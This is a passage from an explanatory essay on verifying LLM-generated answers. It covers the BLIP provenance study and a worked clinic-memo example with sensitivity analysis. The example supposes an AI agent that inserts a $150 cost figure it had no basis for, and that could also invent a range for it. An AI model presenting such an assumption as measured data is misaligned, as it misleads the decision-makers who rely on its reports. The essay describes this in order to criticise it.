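The data behind an answer may be a long document instead of a table. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes work with journalists who wanted to extract the names of police officers who had used force from thousands of case files. One file was 35 pages long, and the journalists often had to read such documents themselves to confirm an answer.

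Their system, BLIP, repeatedly removes parts of a document and asks the same model the same question again. It stops when the remaining passage still produces the original answer but removing any one sentence would change it. In five sets of documents, the passages averaged 3% to 11% of the full text. Finding a passage cost slightly more than asking the question once.

Asking a model which sentences support its answer is simpler but less reliable. When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the sentences it had selected, it reproduced the original answer 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the documents. BLIP's passages always yielded the original answer. Lin and colleagues report this as 100% accuracy, but the original answer could still be wrong.

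Eight people then used BLIP's passages to assess answers about police, legal, scientific and financial documents. They rated these passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages that software had chosen for their similarity to the question and answer. They thought BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. When they had no passage, they typically made about two keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches.

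These averages are rough because the study had so few participants, though the difference is large. The study also measured how useful people found the passages, not how many wrong answers they caught.

A passage can also reproduce an answer without supporting it. If someone asks when a paper was published, BLIP may find the same year in the paper's reference list, where it is the date of a different work. When the model's answer is wrong, BLIP finds a passage that leads the model to the same wrong answer. That passage could help a careful reader spot the misunderstanding but reassure someone who only looks for a matching number. In one case, a passage named the "involved officer" but left it unclear whether that officer had used force.

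### A link to an assumption

Suppose an AI agent wrote the clinic memo and saved its inputs in a file. One line in the file gives the cost per missed visit as 150, a value the agent had no basis for.

| System | What it would provide for the $150 |
|---|---|
| SymGen | A link to "cost per missed visit: 150" |
| Clickstream system, adapted to the memo | The multiplication, with 150 as an input |
| Checker with decoys | No result, because it skips whole numbers |
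| BLIP, asked for the estimated saving | A passage that includes the $150 |

The link and the multiplication would be accurate, but they would only lead the manager back to the $150, a figure the agent had assumed, not measured. A working link might even make matters worse if the manager took it as a sign that someone had looked up the cost.

If the file did not contain the cost, SymGen would show the $150 as plain text. A missing link would be more informative than a link to an assumption, if the manager noticed it. An interface could help by listing every input missing from the clinic's records, which for the memo would be the 18%, the 31% and the $150.

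Such a list would include a common figure like $150 even if the model had assigned it a high probability, whereas highlighting based on the model's confidence would miss it. But the planted errors in the SymGen and clickstream experiments all involved numbers that had underlying data, so those results don't show whether readers would question an unlinked assumption.

Many business decisions require estimates, so an assumption can be reasonable. The memo could label the number "assumed by the finance office, based on the average fee" and let the manager change it. Law and colleagues describe a system by Kazemitabaar and colleagues that separates an AI analysis into assumptions, a plan and code, all of which the user can edit. It was designed for people who can program, but a manager would not need that skill to use a list of assumptions in a memo.

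### How much depends on the $150?

Once the assumptions are separate, the software can show how the result changes with each one, which is called sensitivity analysis. If the reminder service costs $30,000 a year, it has to save at least that much each year to pay for itself.

| Input | Value in the memo | Lowest value that covers the $30,000, with the other inputs unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments missed | 18% | 5.4% |
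| Reduction from reminders | 31% | 9.3% |
| Cost per missed visit | $150 | $45 |

With these thresholds, the manager has an easier question to answer. The finance office may not know whether a missed visit costs exactly $150, but it can probably say whether the cost is above $45. The manager also knows how carefully to count missed appointments, since a rough count would be enough to tell 9% from 5.4%.

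However, the table changes only one input at a time, and none of the three has a proper basis. Halving any one of them reduces the saving to $50,220, which still covers the cost of the service. Halving two reduces it to $25,110, which doesn't, and halving all three reduces it to $12,555. A useful display would therefore let the manager change several inputs together, because testing them one at a time could make a purchase that loses money look safe.

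Showing a range for each input has a similar weakness. The AI system could replace the $150 with "$100 to $200" and report a saving of $66,960 to $133,920. This looks more cautious, but the system could have invented both ends as easily as it invented the single figure. The manager would learn more if each end came from data, such as the clinic's accounts for a quiet month and a busy one.
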